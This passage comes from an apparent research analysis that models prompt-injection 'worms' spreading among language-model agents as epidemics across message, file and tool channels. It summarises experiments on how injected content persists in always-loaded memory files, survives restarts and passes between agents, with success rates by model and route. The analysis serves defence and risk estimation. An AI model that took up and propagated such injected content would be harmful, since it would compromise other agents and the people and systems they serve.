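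Two agents alone would soon end up clean by chance, but the same pattern can occur in a large population. Suppose 100 planning agents each send instructions to 20 of 400 workers, and the workers never reply by message. Each worker files its results in a store from which 5 planners read, and the planners never write to the store. Each channel alone has an eigenvalue of 0, but the two together have an eigenvalue of √(20 × 5) = 10. If β/μ is 0.15 in both channels, a compromised planner compromises 3 workers on average, and each of those compromises 0.75 planners. Each lap from planners to workers and back multiplies the number of compromised planners by 2.25, so R, the average factor per step, is √2.25 = 1.5. Neither channel could sustain compromise alone at any transmission rate, so testing them one at a time would not reveal that they can sustain it together.

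A cruder limit still holds for one-way links. The combined eigenvalue can't exceed the largest total rate at which any single agent transmits across all its channels. For the planners and workers this limit is 20β, twice the true value of 10β, so it overestimates the risk of an epidemic.

Combining the directed links of all channels into one graph shows the loops that cross channels. *Giant components in directed multiplex networks* (2014) describes the usual shape of an ordinary directed network as a bow tie, with a core in which every node can reach every other, a set of nodes that lead into the core, and a set that the core leads to. Compromise can sustain itself only within groups whose members can all reach one another, such as the core. Agents downstream of the core can be compromised from it repeatedly, while agents upstream can start an outbreak but can't be compromised by the core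 in return.

In *Directionality reduces the impact of epidemics in multilayer networks*, Wang, Aleta and colleagues (2019) studied a somewhat different case. They simulated the SIS model on pairs of layers with 20,000 nodes, giving each node a separate copy in each layer. Their directed layers contained loops of their own, so the simulations don't isolate a loop that exists only across channels. When the links between copies were the same, one-way links within the layers always led to a higher threshold than two-way links. The difference was small when links were placed at random and large when the number of links per node followed a power law. The direction of the links between copies could change the threshold by up to a factor of two.

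The finding that direction reduces spread is consistent with the loop example. If agents 1 and 2 could influence each other in both directions through both channels, the combined eigenvalue would be β₁ + β₂, which is at least twice the loop's √(β₁β₂). One-way links make spread harder than two-way links, but they also allow two channels with low eigenvalues to have a high eigenvalue together.

### The threshold as a curve

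With a single channel, the threshold is one number. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2013) show in *Multiple routes transmitted epidemics on multiplex networks* that with two transmission routes it becomes a set of points, one for each critical combination of the two rates. In the running example, these points form a straight line, given by the mean-field condition 30β₁ + 10β₂ = μ.

| Message rate β₁/μ | Critical tool rate β₂/μ |
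|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.033 | 0 |

Each increase of 0.01 in the message rate lowers the critical tool rate by 0.03, because agents have three times as many message links.

If each channel had its own state and hardly any compromise crossed between channels, the safe combinations would fill a rectangle, with the message rate below 0.033 and the tool rate below 0.1. With one state per agent, only the triangle under the line is safe, which is half the rectangle. When the channels add fully, the safe region is 1/6 of the corresponding box for three channels and 1/24 for four. Checking each channel against its own limit therefore becomes a less reliable test of whether the whole system is safe as the number of channels grows.

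For two-way links in general, the two limits on the combined eigenvalue place the boundary somewhere between the straight line and the edges of the rectangle. One-way links can produce quite different shapes. For the planners and workers, the boundary is the curve 100β₁β₂ = μ², which never touches either axis, so any message rate is safe if the store's transmission rate is low enough, and vice versa.

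Zhao and colleagues tested the idea with SIR simulations on two randomly linked layers of 2,000 nodes, which had averages of 5.922 and 5.965 links per node. Infected nodes recovered after one step, so the transmission rate was the probability of transmission along a link. Alone, the layers had thresholds of 0.169 and 0.168. With a rate of 0.12 in both layers, about 30% below each threshold, the average outbreak reached 30% of the nodes. With rates of 0.14 and 0.15, it reached 45%.

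### Why two values of R add up

For SIR, it helps to replace the rate with T, the probability that a compromised agent passes compromise along a given link before being cleaned. If transmission and cleaning have constant rates, T = β/(β + μ). *Epidemic spreading and bond percolation in multilayer networks* (2016) shows that the SIR threshold calculated with these probabilities is exact for very large networks with few short loops, while the corresponding SIS result is approximate even for those networks.

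Suppose links are placed at random and independently in each layer, with an average of k₁ message links and k₂ tool links per agent. The number of links per agent in each layer then follows a Poisson distribution. An agent that has just been compromised by message tends to have more message links than average, because agents with many message links are more likely to receive the compromise. For a Poisson distribution, the average excess is exactly one link, so the agent has k₁ message links on average besides the one the compromise arrived through. Since the layers are independent, it also has k₂ tool links on average.

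An agent compromised through a tool has the same averages, by the same argument. Whatever the route, a compromised agent therefore compromises T₁k₁ + T₂k₂ others on average early in the outbreak. The first term is the message channel's own R and the second is the tool channel's, so

R = R₁ + R₂

Two channels at 0.6 each give a combined R of 1.2, which can sustain an outbreak that eventually compromises about 31% of the population (the nonzero solution of s = 1 − e^(−1.2s), where s is the share compromised). Either channel alone would produce outbreaks of 2.5 agents on average, including the first. Combining channels also enlarges outbreaks when the total stays below the threshold. Two channels at 0.45 each would produce outbreaks averaging 1.8 agents separately and 10 agents together.

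Yağan, Qian and colleagues (2011) prove this sum rule for information that spreads both face to face and through an online social network, in *Conjoining Speeds up Information Diffusion in Overlaying Social-Physical Networks*. *Finite connected components in infinite directed and multiplex networks* (2017) gives a matching result about connectedness alone, showing that two layers together can contain a giant connected group when neither layer has one.

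Simulations by Zhao and colleagues provide another comparison for the rule. At a rate of 0.12 in both layers, R is 0.12 × (5.922 + 5.965), or 1.43, which predicts that an outbreak that takes hold reaches 53% of the nodes. The simulated average was only 30%. But when R is 1.43, an outbreak from one node takes hold only about 53% of the time, so an average that included the failed outbreaks would be 28%. With rates of 0.14 in one layer and 0.15 in the other, the same calculation gives 49%, compared with the simulated 45%. Including failed outbreaks would explain the gap, although Zhao and colleagues say only that they averaged over 500 runs.

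Their formula for the critical curve is slightly inaccurate because it weights an agent at the end of a message link by its links in both channels, when only its message links should count. For two random layers averaging 6 and 2 links per agent, this puts the first layer's own threshold about 4% too high. Yağan and colleagues' formula avoids this error.

### When only some agents use a channel

Yağan and colleagues also allow for people who don't use the online network. Suppose every agent uses messages but only a share α uses the shared tools, and let R₂ be the tool channel's value among its own users. For random layers, their condition for spread to take hold can be rearranged as

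(1 − R₁)(1 − R₂) < αR₁R₂

when both R₁ and R₂ are below 1. This has the same form as the condition for two interconnected populations, but the agents that use both channels now take the place of the coupling. If every agent uses the tools, α is 1 and the condition reduces to R₁ + R₂ > 1. If both channels are at 0.6, spread can take hold once 44% of the agents use the tools.

| Share using the second channel (α) | Value needed in each channel, if equal |
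|---|---|
| 10% | 0.760 |
| 50% | 0.586 |
| 90% | 0.514 |
| 100% | 0.500 |

Yağan and colleagues simulated the first three cases on networks of 200,000 nodes, and the thresholds matched the formula. Even when only one agent in ten uses the second channel, the two channels can sustain spread at values well below 1.

The effect disappears if the share of the population using the second channel shrinks toward zero as the population grows. Yağan and colleagues prove that such a channel changes neither the population-wide threshold nor the expected share of the population reached, however densely its users are linked. But a small, tightly linked group of agents could still sustain compromise among its own members, which may matter a great deal if those agents have access to sensitive systems.

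### When channels add up to more than their sum

The sum rule is exact for Poisson layers, but in other cases the combined R of two channels can be greater than the sum of their separate values. In the running example, every agent has exactly 30 message links and 10 tool links. In an SIR outbreak with messages alone, a compromised agent can pass the compromise on through 29 links, since the sender can't be compromised again. With tools alone, it can use 9 links. The separate values of R are therefore 29T and 9T, which add up to 38T. But an agent that uses both channels has 40 links, of which 39 remain, so the combined value is 39T. The extra link is there because an agent compromised through a tool still has all 30 of its message links, and an agent compromised by message still has all 10 of its tool links.

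The difference hardly matters with this many links, since the SIR threshold for β/μ is 1/38, or 0.026, close to the mean-field 0.025. When agents have few links, it can determine whether a compromise spreads. Suppose agents pass work around a ring in one channel and around a second ring in another, with the order of the agents shuffled at random between the two. In either ring alone, a compromised agent has one onward link, so R equals T and can't exceed 1. With both rings, it has one link left in the ring that the compromise came through and two in the other, so R is 3T. The compromise can therefore spread widely once T is above one third, whereas adding the two rings' separate R values would put the threshold at one half.

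This is consistent with the upper limit on eigenvalues, since two rings, each with an eigenvalue of 2, have a combined eigenvalue of exactly 4. The eigenvalue also counts the link back to the sender, which in a ring is half of each node's links.

### When one merged network is enough

Battiston and colleagues conclude from theoretical work, including that of Zhao and colleagues, that one-state spreading shows "no remarkable effect" compared with spreading on a single-layer network. Two channels can still sustain an outbreak that neither could sustain alone, because the merged network is itself a single-layer network with more links than either layer, and the added links lower its threshold.

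In the continuous-time model, the two channels are exactly equivalent to a single merged network. When one agent can reach another by both routes, the two links act like one link with rate β₁ + β₂, and which one transmitted the compromise doesn't affect what happens afterwards. But the merged network must keep each link's direction and rate. Treating message and tool links as equal would misstate the threshold whenever one channel transmits more readily, and ignoring direction would add loops that don't exist.

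A calculation that combines the channels also has to keep the actual pattern of links. Yağan and colleagues compare their exact result with that of a random network in which each agent has the same total number of links but the links don't belong to particular channels. For R₁ = 0.6, R₂ = 0.8 and 20% of agents in the second channel, the random network gives R = 0.89, so spread should die out, but the exact value is 1.03, so it can take hold. The results differ because a link in the second channel always leads to another user of that channel, who has further links there. Rewiring the links at random loses this concentration. An operator who knows only how many links each agent has in total could therefore mistake an unsafe system for a safe one.

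## Which description fits language-model agents?

Which of the two descriptions fits depends largely on where an agent keeps harmful content between receiving it and passing it on, because an agent can only send through a channel what it has in its context while using that channel.

### Where the content is stored

An agent's context lasts for one session, which may be a single conversation or task, so harmful content held in context fits per-channel compromise only if each channel has its own sessions. If an agent answers messages in one session and uses shared tools in another, and nothing passes between the two, harmful content that arrives by message can affect the rest of that conversation but not the tool use. This is per-channel compromise with ε near zero. If the agent does both in the same session, the content is present for both, and the compromise is agent-wide until the session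 ends.

Persistent memory removes the separation between channels. Many agents have a memory or settings file that their software loads at the start of every session, on any channel. Agent-wide compromise assumes both that one harmful entry in such a file can influence messages, documents and tool calls, and that deleting the entry cleans the agent on every channel.

Stored content also lasts. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of assistants whose owners exchange files, followed 1,473 compromised agents and found almost no loss from memory over up to 15 time steps. *AgentWorm* restarted compromised agents five times in each of 90 trials, and the content was still in every agent's settings file after the last restart. A restart therefore doesn't count as recovery for these agents.

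*AgentWorm* also tested whether an agent would pass the content on outside the conversation in which it had arrived, by sending the agent a routine request in a fresh chat channel and checking its reply for the content. With the most compliant model, Minimax-M2.5, agents stored the content in 96% of trials and passed it on in 95%. With the most resistant, Kimi-K2.5, the figures were 65% and 55%. If only agents that had stored the content passed it on, 85% to 99% of them did so, depending on the model. Both channels were chats, so the test shows that compromise can spread beyond one conversation, but it doesn't measure how well compromise moves from messages to files or tools.

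An agent that has stored the content must also see it again to pass it on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested agents that met in pairs and lost their context between meetings. When a compromised agent had saved the content in the file that its software always loads into its standing instructions, it compromised the next agent in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% when it had saved the content in another file. Most of the failures in the second group came from the compromised agent, which often overlooked or dismissed the saved content and never tried to pass it on.

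Harmful content can also persist outside the agent, in files. In one run of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a file written at step 5 directly compromised 14 agents over the following 41 steps. In another, an agent read a harmful file without taking up its content, but the file stayed in circulation and compromised three other agents. Pairwise links from writers to readers don't capture this later spread. The threshold calculation can still account for it by counting every agent that a compromised agent's files eventually compromise, including those that read a file after its author has been cleaned.

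| Where the content is | When an agent meets it again | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | Until that conversation ends | Per-channel, if each channel has its own conversations |
| A file loaded in every session | In every session | Agent-wide |
| A file the agent may or may not open | Only if it opens the file | Between the two |
| A shared document | Whenever any agent reads it | Neither, because the document outlasts the compromise of its author |

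### A success rate for changing channels

Many agents fall between the two extremes. Min, Gwak and colleagues (2016) model the whole range in *Layer-switching cost and optimality in information spreading on multiplex networks*. They start from the premise that someone who reads news on Twitter is more likely to repeat it there than by email or in person. In their model, the chance of passing content along a link therefore depends on both the link's channel and the channel the content arrived by.

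Each agent has one SIR state. Let Tⱼᵢ be the probability that an agent compromised through channel i passes the compromise along a given link in channel j before it recovers. Early in an outbreak there are two types of compromised agent, one for each route of arrival, so the next-generation matrix has four entries:

| | Compromises by message (1) | Compromises by shared tool (2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent compromised by message** | T₁₁κ₁ | T₂₁K₁ |
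| **Agent compromised by shared tool** | T₁₂K₂ | T₂₂κ₂ |

Here κ₁ is the average number of further message links of an agent that the compromise reached by message, and K₁ is the average number of tool links of the same agent. κ₂ and K₂ are the equivalents for an agent reached through a tool. In terms of the numbers of links k₁ and k₂ that each agent has, with averages z₁ and z₂,

κᵢ = (⟨kᵢ²⟩ − zᵢ)/zᵢ and Kᵢ = ⟨k₁k₂⟩/zᵢ

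where the angle brackets stand for an average over all agents. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix is

R = ½ [T₁₁κ₁ + T₂₂κ₂ + √((T₁₁κ₁ − T₂₂κ₂)² + 4T₁₂T₂₁K₁K₂)]

The formula becomes simpler if links are random and independent in each layer. Then κ₁ = z₁ and K₁ = z₂, as in the argument for why two values of R add up. Let s be the relative crossing success, meaning the chance of passing content through a channel when it arrived by the other one, divided by the chance when it arrived by the same one. With R₁ = T₁₁z₁ and R₂ = T₂₂z₂ for the separate channels,

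R = ½ [R₁ + R₂ + √((R₁ − R₂)² + 4s²R₁R₂)]

At s = 0 this equals the larger of R₁ and R₂, so the stronger channel alone sets the threshold. At s = 1 it equals R₁ + R₂.

Take two channels at 0.6 each. A compromised agent compromises 0.6 others through the channel by which the content arrived and 0.6s through the other, so R = 0.6(1 + s). This is 0.6 if content never changes channel and 1.2 if changing channel costs nothing. It exceeds 1 once s is above two thirds. Two channels at 0.9 and 0.3 also add up to 1.2, but they respond differently to s:

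| Relative crossing success s | R for channels at 0.6 and 0.6 | R for channels at 0.9 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

When the channels are unequal, a small s has little effect because content has to cross from one to the other and back, as in the per-channel model. The unequal pair still reaches the threshold at a lower s than the equal pair, 0.51, because its stronger channel can almost sustain spread by itself.

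For two channels that are each below 1, the condition for spread to take hold is

(1 − R₁)(1 − R₂) < s²R₁R₂

This is the same condition as for a second channel that only a share α of agents use, with s² in place of α. Two channels at 0.6 needed 44% of agents to use both, so here s must be about two thirds, the square root of 0.44. If the crossing rates differ by direction, their product replaces s², so crossing in only one direction again leaves the threshold unchanged.

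Crossing between channels makes outbreaks larger even when spread can't sustain itself. For the two channels at 0.6, the average outbreak, including the first agent, grows from 2.5 agents at s = 0 to 10 at s = 0.5.

Above the threshold, the chance that an outbreak takes hold also depends on the channel through which it begins. If messages have R = 1.2, tools have R = 0.4, and s = 0.5, the equations of Min and colleagues give a 47% chance when the first agent was compromised by message and 34% when it was compromised through a tool. With s = 1, the two chances would be equal.

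### Why a switching cost can lower the threshold

In the calculations above, a higher s always raises R or leaves it unchanged. Min and colleagues nevertheless find that making it harder to switch channels can lower the threshold. The reason is that they hold the average transmission rate fixed, as if agents had a limited amount of effort to spend on spreading. If λ is the average rate multiplied by the time an agent stays compromised, then

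λ(same channel) = (1 + δ)λ and λ(other channel) = (1 − δ)λ

with a transmission probability of 1 − e^(−λ) for each, using the value for the route. The switching cost δ runs from 0, where agents treat both channels alike, to 1, where content never changes channel. Raising δ makes crossing harder and also makes spread within each channel easier.

Setting R = 1 in their formula and solving for λ shows how the two effects compete. The table gives this critical λ for agents with 2.5 links on average, split between two random layers in three ways.

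| Average links in each layer | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 and 1.25 | 0.511 | 0.548 | 0.805 |
| 1.59 and 0.91 | 0.511 | 0.514 | 0.497 |
| 1.875 and 0.625 | 0.511 | 0.456 | 0.381 |

At δ = 0, the outbreak can spread over all 2.5 links per agent, so each link needs a transmission probability of 0.4. At δ = 1, it has to survive in one layer, but it spreads at double the rate. If that layer has only 1.25 links per agent, each needs a probability of 0.8, and doubling the rate doesn't make up for the lost links. If it has 1.875, each needs only 0.53, which the doubled rate reaches at a lower λ than at δ = 0. When the layers differ moderately, the threshold can rise and then fall as the switching cost increases.

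Well above the threshold, a high switching cost usually limits the outbreak by keeping content out of much of the network. In simulations with 10,000 nodes by Min and colleagues, the same switching cost could help an outbreak start when transmission was weak and reduce its size when transmission was strong.

Whether this trade-off applies to agents depends on whether they send more messages within a channel when they cross between channels less. A filter that removes harmful content when an agent copies it from messages to files lowers s without changing the message rate, so R cannot rise. An instruction to reply only through the channel a request came from might lead agents to send more through that channel, which could lower the threshold.

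Min and colleagues also consider a case in which the transmission rate depends only on the channel by which the content arrived, for instance because people trust one source more. In random independent layers, this gives R = T₁z₁ + T₂z₂, where T₁ is the transmission rate on every outgoing channel after content arrives by message, and T₂ is the rate after it arrives through a tool. The two channels' contributions therefore add in full, even if content from one is much less effective. The difference in storage that Papadopoulos and colleagues measured could work this way. If content from tools usually ended up in a file that the agent rarely opens, the agent would pass it on less often through every channel. Per-channel compromise would instead appear as a difference between outgoing channels for content that arrived in the same way, so low onward spread after arrival by one channel is not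 evidence of it.

The researchers tested their model on a network of 456,631 Twitter accounts, with retweets as one layer and replies as the other. At low transmission rates, the switching cost made a difference of 10% to 50% in the share of accounts reached. The links came from Twitter data, but the researchers chose the values of δ, so the result doesn't show how much people lose by switching between retweets and replies.

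### Estimating R for one channel

The formula for s requires a value of R for each channel. If a compromised agent exposes n clean agents on that channel and each takes up the content with probability p, a simple estimate is R = pn.

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, every agent on the trading forum reads every post, so n is the number of agents minus one. With 51 agents, spread can take hold if more than 2% of readers take up the content. With 501 agents, the threshold falls to 0.2%. A private message has only one reader. The paper argues that ten readers on a channel are enough for one compromised agent to start an outbreak, even when the agents use the frontier model that best resists injected instructions in LivePI, a benchmark for such attacks. Under the simple formula, this requires a success rate above 10%.

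Papadopoulos and colleagues express the same idea as a minimum number of contacts. Spread grows when each compromised agent meets more than 1/p others. *AgentWorm* multiplies five contacts by a success rate of 0.84 to get 4.2 new compromises per cycle.

The number n should count different clean agents, because repeated contacts with the same agent add less than the multiplication suggests. In *AgentWorm*, agents running DeepSeek-V3.2 were compromised in 54% of trials on the first attempt and in 78% within three attempts, compared with the 90% expected if the attempts were independent. With GLM-5, the rate rose only from 48% to 56%, compared with an expected 86%. An agent that has resisted once is evidently more likely than average to resist again.

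The success rate and the number of readers also have to be measured on the same channel. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and tried to produce content that would spread through its posts. The method that worked for direct messages failed. Agents were more suspicious of posts, unrelated posts distracted them, and when a post did compromise an agent, its reposts were too diluted to continue the chain. Multiplying the success rate of a direct message by the number of people or agents reading a forum can therefore give a high R for a channel on which nothing spreads.

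### Spread through shared files

*Share-Borne AI Virus* estimates R from observed chains of compromise instead of by multiplication. Each simulated person has an assistant with a private workspace and memory. The assistants can't message one another, so files are the only channel between them. An assistant reads, writes or edits files only when its owner asks. The researchers ran four models in 36 settings with 3 to 12 agents each, starting with one harmful file. The share of agents that took up the content was 38% with GPT-5.6 Luna, 47% with Kimi-K2.6, 85% with GPT-OSS-120B and 98% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

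They then ran each model once in three larger settings, with 30 agents, up to 60 time steps and three harmful files at the start. To estimate R, they traced each new compromise to the agent whose file had probably caused it and counted how many others each agent compromised. The table gives the average for agents compromised in the first 15 steps, when most of the population was still clean. The success rates come from the smaller settings.

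| Model | Success per harmful file read | Early R | Agents reached in the larger settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 1.3 | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76% | 2.1 | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 1.6 | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 1.6 | 90–100% |

R fell below 1 later in the runs as clean agents became scarce. The early values rest on only 19 to 30 agents per model, and a single agent that compromised 19 others raised the value for Kimi-K2.6. Nobody cleaned the agents, so R here counts how many others an agent compromised before the run ended or the clean agents ran out, rather than during the average time 1/μ before cleaning. An operator who regularly cleans agents could expect a lower value.

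The attack also used an outside server to keep the content intact from one file to the next. The researchers tuned a version without the server for one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and estimate that it reached a second assistant in 35% of runs and a third in 18%. It failed to spread mainly because compromised assistants left the content out of the files they wrote. The researchers searched much less for an effective version of this attack than for one with the server, and they regard its rates as a lower bound.

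Multiplying an agent's number of partners by the success rate can overestimate R. Agents in the larger settings exchanged files with three to nine others. With six partners, the success rates in the table would give an R between 4 and 6, but the observed R was 1.3 to 2.1. The estimate is too high because a partner may not read a harmful file while the partner is still uncompromised, and because a compromised agent doesn't reproduce the harmful content in everything it writes. Across the smaller settings, 69% of the files written by compromised agents contained it. In the larger settings, 53% of compromised agents compromised no others, while the 20% that compromised the most caused 69% of all transmissions.

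In the smaller settings, the number of agents, the average number of partners and other network properties had almost no correlation with the share of agents compromised. This doesn't contradict the eigenvalue theory. With at most 12 agents, an outbreak soon runs out of uncompromised ones, and the researchers arranged every setting so that the first agent could reach all the others through a sequence of file exchanges. The number of links matters most for whether spread takes hold in a large population close to its threshold, which these settings don't test.

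### Spread through messages

In the main experiment on long chains in *Mind Viruses*, messages were the only channel between agents. Two agents, each with its own isolated files, exchanged text for a session, and the researchers then wiped both agents' contexts. If the second agent's files contained content that would probably lead it to infect others, the researchers counted it as compromised and paired it with clean agents in the next round. They ran chains of up to ten rounds, with content that promoted an ideology or led agents to carry out an action.

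For the second kind, the success rate dropped a little after the first round and then stayed roughly constant. It was 55% per meeting when the compromised agent stored the content in the file that is always loaded, and 17% when it used another file. Because 88% of compromised agents used the always-loaded file, the average was about 50%. Compromise would grow if each compromised agent met more than two clean agents before someone cleaned it. If all agents stored the content in other files, each would have to meet about six.

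This experiment measures p but not n, since the researchers decided who met whom. They also selected the content for its ability to spread over two rounds, so the rates apply to a successful attack rather than typical text. Susceptibility depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning in the agent's standing instructions almost stopped the spread, and when p is near zero, even many readers don't produce an epidemic. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts to spread content but no evidence of very successful spread.

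A second experiment gave six coding agents two channels, a common set of project files and direct messages. The first compromised agent could use only messages, but the agents it compromised could use both. Spread was much weaker when the first agent could contact only one other, which then had to pass the content on. The researchers judged compromise from each agent's memory file at the end, and that score can't distinguish content that arrived by message from content that arrived in a shared file. The experiment shows that compromise can spread in a system with two channels, but gives no value for either channel's R or for s.

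### What AgentWorm's projection assumes

*AgentWorm* reports far higher values of R, between 21 and 32, from a projection for 40,000 agents. The researchers first ran 2,250 trials in which a compromised agent tried to compromise another, using five models and three routes. They counted a success only if the second agent stored the content, acted on it after a restart and passed it on. Depending on the model, between 40% and 84% of trials succeeded. For the projection, they assumed that in each cycle every compromised agent contacts five peers and operators clean 5% of compromised agents.

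The clean-up rate strongly affects R. If operators clean 5% of compromised agents per cycle, an agent stays compromised for 20 cycles on average and keeps making contacts throughout. The researchers also projected a case where operators clean half of the compromised agents per cycle. Their formula gives an R of 1.6 to 2.4 for that case, with 37% to 58% of agents compromised at equilibrium. Both clean-up rates are assumptions, so the trials support the success rates but not a particular value of R.

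An R above 20 also requires a supply of new clean agents, because an agent that always contacts the same five peers can't compromise more than five others, except by reinfecting agents after someone has cleaned them. At the study's success rates, though, compromise could take hold with far fewer contacts than the projection assumes. If one of the five peers is the agent that passed on the content, four remain, and the most resistant model's success rate of 40% gives an R of 1.6, which is still above the threshold of 1.

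The projection also treats all contacts as one network with one success rate per model, although the trials found large differences between routes. Averaged across models, success was 51% for links to web pages, 55% for text sent directly and 82% for shared add-on packages. With GLM-5, it was 39% for links, 39% for direct text and 90% for packages. GLM-5's overall average is 56%, so ten contacts would give an R of 5.6. But the total would be 4.4 for nine direct messages and one package, and 8.5 for nine packages and one direct message. These totals also assume that s = 1.

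The trials don't give a value for s, because each used a single route. A compromised agent always passed the content on by the route it had arrived through, so the trials can't show how a change of route affects transmission.

### What it would take to measure s

An experiment could measure the entries in Min and colleagues' matrix directly. Researchers would compromise agents through messages, record how often their contacts took up the content through messages and through shared tools, and then repeat the test with agents compromised through tools. Dividing the success rate for content that changed channel by the rate for content that stayed would give s in each direction. The receiving agents would need to run the same model and be equally exposed to both groups; otherwise the comparison would confuse the effect of changing channel with the receivers' resistance.

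The tests above don't provide these figures. The file study and the long-chain experiment with messages each have only one channel. The coding-team experiment has two but doesn't separate them, and the *AgentWorm* trials keep each outbreak on one route. The results on storage give only a rough idea of what s might be. If a change of channel reduced success as much as storing the content in an ordinary file did in *Mind Viruses*, s would be 17/55, or about 0.3. Two channels with an R of 0.6 each would then have a combined R of 0.79, and outbreaks would die out. But an agent that loads the same memory in every session has the content whichever channel it uses next, so s could be close to 1 and the combined R close to 1.2.

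For agents with this kind of memory, agent-wide compromise is the better starting assumption. Per-channel compromise is reasonable when each channel has its own sessions and agents can't carry content between them through memory or files. An operator who doesn't know s can use s = 1. As long as content doesn't spread better after changing channel than it does by staying, this gives the highest R for the measured channels, so if R is below 1 at s = 1, it is also below 1 at any lower s.

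## How does overlap between channels change the threshold?

When an agent compromised through one channel can spread the compromise through all of them, how much a second channel adds depends on how far it overlaps with the first. Two channels can overlap in three ways:

- **Shared membership:** the same agents use both channels.
- **Shared hubs:** the same agents have many links in both channels.
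- **Shared pairs:** the same two agents are linked in both channels, for example because they message each other and also edit the same files.

The threshold falls when channels share members or hubs. It usually rises a little when the same pairs of agents are connected in more than one channel, unless an agent needs to encounter the content more than once before adopting it.

### Shared membership

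*Epidemic spreading on time-varying multiplex networks* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) studies two layers of 100,000 nodes each, in which a share p of the nodes belongs to both. Each node has its own probability a of becoming active in each time step. An active node links to m random others in its layer, and all links disappear at the end of the step. Most nodes are rarely active and a few are active often. Spread follows the SIS model, and a node in both layers has the same state in both.

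If p is 0, the layers have independent thresholds, so compromise can persist in one and die out in the other. Each layer's threshold, for the chance of transmission per contact divided by the recovery rate, is

1 / (m(⟨a⟩ + √⟨a²⟩))

The threshold falls as p grows, because a node in both layers can be compromised through one and spread the compromise through the other. With the main simulations' settings, the formula for p = 1 gives a threshold 35% below that of a single layer. When p is close to 0, the threshold barely changes.

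Shared membership also affects the threshold less when one channel is much busier than the other. If active nodes make three times as many contacts in one layer, full membership lowers the threshold by only about 10% compared with the busier layer alone. With ten times as many contacts, the reduction is less than 3%. The share of nodes in the quieter layer that become infected still depends strongly on p.

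Buono, Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues (2013), in *Epidemics in partially overlapped multiplex networks*, derive the SIR threshold for permanent links. Both layers have the same number of nodes, and a share q of each layer's nodes belongs to both. For random layers with R₁ and R₂ below 1, their formula means that spread can take hold if

(1 − R₁)(1 − R₂) < q²R₁R₂

In general, the overlap factor in the threshold condition is the share of message users who also use tools, multiplied by the share of tool users who also use messages. When everyone used messages and a share α also used tools, this factor was α, because an agent compromised through a tool could always continue by message and only the crossing from messages to tools was uncertain. Here the factor is q², because an agent reached through either channel may not use the other, and each crossing has probability q. Two channels at 0.6 each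 can sustain spread together once two thirds of each channel's users belong to both.

For random layers averaging 6 and 4 links per node, the formula gives these thresholds for the transmission probability T:

| Share of each layer's nodes in both (q) | Threshold for T |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 |
| 0.2 | 0.156 |
| 0.5 | 0.131 |
| 1 | 0.100 |

Simulated outbreak sizes in a population of 100,000 matched the theory. The threshold falls partly because agents have more links on average as the overlap q grows. Each layer keeps its links, but the two layers together contain fewer distinct agents, so the average rises from 5 links per agent at q = 0 to 10 at q = 1.

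Buono and colleagues also stress that a few shared nodes are enough to lower a layer's threshold. With none, the layer with 4 links per node can't have an epidemic until T reaches 0.25. With even a few, it has one as soon as T passes the other layer's threshold of about 0.167, because infection keeps arriving from that layer. The threshold drops abruptly, but the amount of infection rises only gradually as more nodes are shared. At T = 0.2 with 1% of nodes shared, their equations give an outbreak that reaches 31% of the better-connected layer and only about 1.5% of the other.

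### Shared hubs

In an example with 102 agents and two star-shaped layers, one hub in each layer links to the other 101 agents, so each layer's Λ is √101 ≈ 10.05. If the same agent is the hub of both layers, every link is doubled and the combined Λ is 20.10.

If the hubs differ, each hub has two links to the other hub, one per channel, and one link to each of the remaining 100 agents. Each of those agents has one link to each hub. With x for the hubs' entries in the leading eigenvector and y for the other agents' entries,

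2x + 100y = Λx

2x = Λy

Substituting y = 2x/Λ into the first equation gives Λ² − 2Λ − 200 = 0, so Λ = 1 + √201 = 15.18. The mean-field threshold for β/μ is 0.066 when the two stars have different hubs and 0.050 when they share one, compared with 0.1 for either star alone.

Stars that share a hub also share every pair, so this example can't show the effect of the hubs by themselves. A large population with random links can, because two random layers rarely link the same pair. Suppose that 10% of agents have 20 links in a given channel and the other 90% have 2, and that both channels follow this pattern. An agent reached by message has 10.5 further message links on average, whichever agents are the tool hubs. But its average number of tool links is 3.8 if the tool hubs are chosen independently, and 11.5 if they are the same agents as the message hubs. The SIR equations then give:

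| Arrangement of hubs | Threshold for T | Share reached at T = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never the same agents in both channels | 0.075 | 74% |
| Chosen independently | 0.070 | 74% |
| The same agents in both channels | 0.046 | 69% |

Either channel alone has a threshold of 0.095. When the two channels share hubs, their combined threshold is about a third lower than when their hubs are independent, but the outbreak is smaller when transmission is strong. It is smaller because agents with few links are the most likely to escape infection, and 90% of agents have only 4 links in total when hubs are shared, compared with 81% when they are independent.

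Zhao and colleagues found both effects in SIR simulations. By changing which nodes in the two layers corresponded, they varied the overlap of hubs without altering either layer. Min and colleagues matched the nodes of random layers in the same order by number of links, in the opposite order, or at random. Matching in the same order gave the lowest threshold, but the smallest outbreaks at high transmission rates. At intermediate rates, the result depended on the details.

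Liu and colleagues found a similar result for networks with temporary links. When the same nodes were the most active in both layers, the threshold was 50% lower than in a single layer, compared with 35% lower when activity in the two layers was unrelated. Pairing the most active nodes in one layer with the least active in the other gave almost the same threshold as random pairing, because most nodes had similarly low activity.

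The effect of shared hubs depends on how much the number of links varies between agents. In Poisson layers with an average of z links per agent, R rises only from 2zT to (2z + 1)T even if every agent has the same number of links in both layers. For z = 6, this lowers the threshold by 8%. Shared hubs matter far more in a system where an orchestrating agent messages every worker and also writes the plan they all read, because that agent is a hub in both channels by design.

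### Shared pairs

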